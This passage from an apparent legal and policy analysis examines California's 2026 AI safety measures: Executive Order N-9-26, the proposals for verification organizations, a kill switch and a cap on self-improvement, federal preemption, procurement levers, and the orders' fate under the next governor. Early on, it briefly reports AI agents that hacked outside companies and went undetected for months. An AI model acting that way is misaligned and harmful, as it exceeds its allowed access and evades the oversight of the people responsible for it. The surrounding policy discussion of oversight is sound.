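He did so in Governor of California's Executive Order N-9-26 of 18 September. Newsom wrote that he was responding to apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI and to AI agents that had hacked outside companies, in some cases undetected for months. The order gave GovOps deadlines in 2027 for carrying out the two new laws. It also asked for recommendations by 16 November on four possible changes to state law:

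- making large frontier developers host a verification organization in their labs
- having such organizations verify the safety documents that developers already file
- requiring a kill switch for frontier models, with regular outside checks that it works
- widening the definition of a reportable incident to include loss of control over a model

N-9-26 gives instructions only to state agencies. By the fall of 2026, Newsom was asking officials to design the kind of rules he had once refused to sign. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, pointed out that he had vetoed tougher rules two years earlier. The vetoed bill was apparently SB 1047, a frontier safety measure that he rejected in the same month as the procurement bill SB 892.

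GovOps delivered an 85-page report, which Newsom released on 18 November. According to the governor's summary, its proposals go well beyond the four questions. The state would set baseline safety standards for AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It could order a model shut down immediately in an emergency, and could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

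The day after the release, Newsom's office published a collection of favorable reactions, *What they are saying* (Governor of California, 2026). Charlie Bullock, who has also analyzed preemption in the federal bills, praised the report but noted that it leaves the legislature to decide who selects and pays the verification organizations. That decision matters a great deal because an organization that relies on a developer for income has a reason to judge it leniently. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside auditing of AI, warned that the technology "is not waiting on the legislative calendar" and suggested a special session.

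| Measure | Does it bind companies directly? | Would the exception for state purchasing protect it? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Yes, large frontier developers | No |
| SB 813 and AB 1405, signed in September 2026 | They set terms for verifiers and auditors, but apparently put no duty on developers | No |
| Executive Order N-9-26, 18 September 2026 | No, it instructs state agencies | No, but it contains no rule for companies that Congress could preempt |
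| Proposals of 18 November 2026 | Only if the legislature enacts them | No |

The exception does not protect any of these measures because none of them concerns what California buys. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, it would displace much of SB 53, one of the laws the Act's sponsors had in mind. It would also displace the proposals on outside testing and incident reporting to the extent that they deal with catastrophic risk.

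The bill's effect on the shutdown power and the cap on self-improvement is less clear, because its ban on state rules covers disclosure, audits and incident reports. Both might fall outside the ban's wording and still be invalid under implied preemption. The bill would let the secretary of commerce suspend a dangerous model, and a developer could argue that Congress did not want a governor to have a competing power. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would be simpler to apply to the cap, which plainly regulates the development of AI models.

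California could try to use its purchasing to recover some of what it lost. It could, for instance, buy frontier models only from developers that had passed a review by a verification organization, which the FRONTIER Act's exception would probably allow. If a model became dangerous, the state could stop using it and paying for it, but as a customer it could not order the developer to shut the model down for everyone else, as a regulator could.

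A contractual promise to limit AI self-improvement would cover research inside the company's own labs. California would struggle to explain how that promise made a benefits chatbot more useful, so a court would have more reason to see it as regulation. A large developer that depended on this research would also readily give up one state's business to continue it.

None of the four sets of measures builds on the Order's certifications. SB 53 came before them, and Newsom mentioned the March order in N-9-26 only in a recital. He could have connected the two orders, because clause 1 allows for kinds of misuse it does not list. DGS could have proposed asking bidders whether a verification organization had reviewed their models. Timing may be part of the explanation, since the March recommendations were due in July, before Newsom had signed SB 813, and GovOps has until May 2027 to post the criteria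 for verification organizations.

Newsom also signed legislation on some of the Order's subjects. Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) lists laws he signed on 30 September. One requires developers of clinical decision tools, which help doctors choose treatments, to take reasonable steps to reduce known or predictable bias. A developer could satisfy clause 1 of the Order by explaining what it does about harmful bias, but the new law requires it to take those steps, even if all its customers are private hospitals. Another law prohibits deleting digital watermarks, while clause 5 of the Order only produces advice for state departments on adding them.

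Newsom was referring to these laws when he asked the rest of the country to follow California. In September his office requested floor preemption, calling on Congress and Trump to adopt the state's framework or treat it "as a floor, not a ceiling".

### After Newsom leaves office

Newsom's term ends on 4 January 2027, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, can rescind the Order unilaterally. Becerra could also stop the certifications without rescinding the Order, by not acting on any recommendations from DGS and CDT.

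No statute appears to protect the Order against this. None of the AI laws that Newsom's office highlighted in September creates vendor certifications, changes the contractor responsibility rules or requires the state CISO to review federal designations. The closest one requires public colleges and universities to create training that covers AI procurement, but it sets no terms for suppliers.

Becerra could rescind N-9-26 just as easily, but GovOps would still have to carry out SB 813 and AB 1405 because the legislature has required it to. Rescinding the order would remove only the governor's deadlines, which fall in May and December 2027, during Becerra's first year.

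Rescinding the March order would affect some of its clauses more than others. Newsom wanted the certifications to fit existing procurement law, so if DGS had already put one into its solicitations, it could presumably keep using it on its own authority. Suppliers that had signed contracts containing a certification would be bound by it until those contracts ended. AskCA and the data minimization toolkit would also remain, although both would need staff and money.

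Clause 2 is more fragile because it depends on a continuing instruction. If Becerra rescinded the clause, the state CISO would no longer have to review new supply chain risk designations, and DGS and CDT would have no duty to issue guidance when a designation was improper. Departments could still use state money to buy from a designated company, but they would have no guidance to reassure them.

Under clause 3, GovOps could only recommend new rules on excluding companies that courts have ruled against. If the legislature wrote such rules into the Public Contract Code, they would stay in force when the governor changed. Otherwise, Becerra's administration would have to decide whether to pursue the idea.

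In his published response to the November proposals, Becerra called them "a starting point that I will build on" and said he intended to move quickly with the legislature on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". The response does not mention the procurement order. Newsom planned one more order. *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that he said, on 2 December or shortly before, that he would highlight new AI safety bills in an order the following week so that state agencies could "hit the ground running".

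Both men therefore seem to want frontier safety rules in statute, and neither has said publicly what should happen to the certifications. Becerra might object to them, judging by his remarks on frontier models. "The companies building this technology do not get to grade their own safety," he said, adding that companies earn trust through verification, "not pinky promises". That objection applies equally to a certification in which a supplier describes its own safeguards and nobody has to check. Becerra could drop clause 1 on those grounds, or keep it and require an outside review, which is close to what Oregon's chief information officer has to work out by 22 December.
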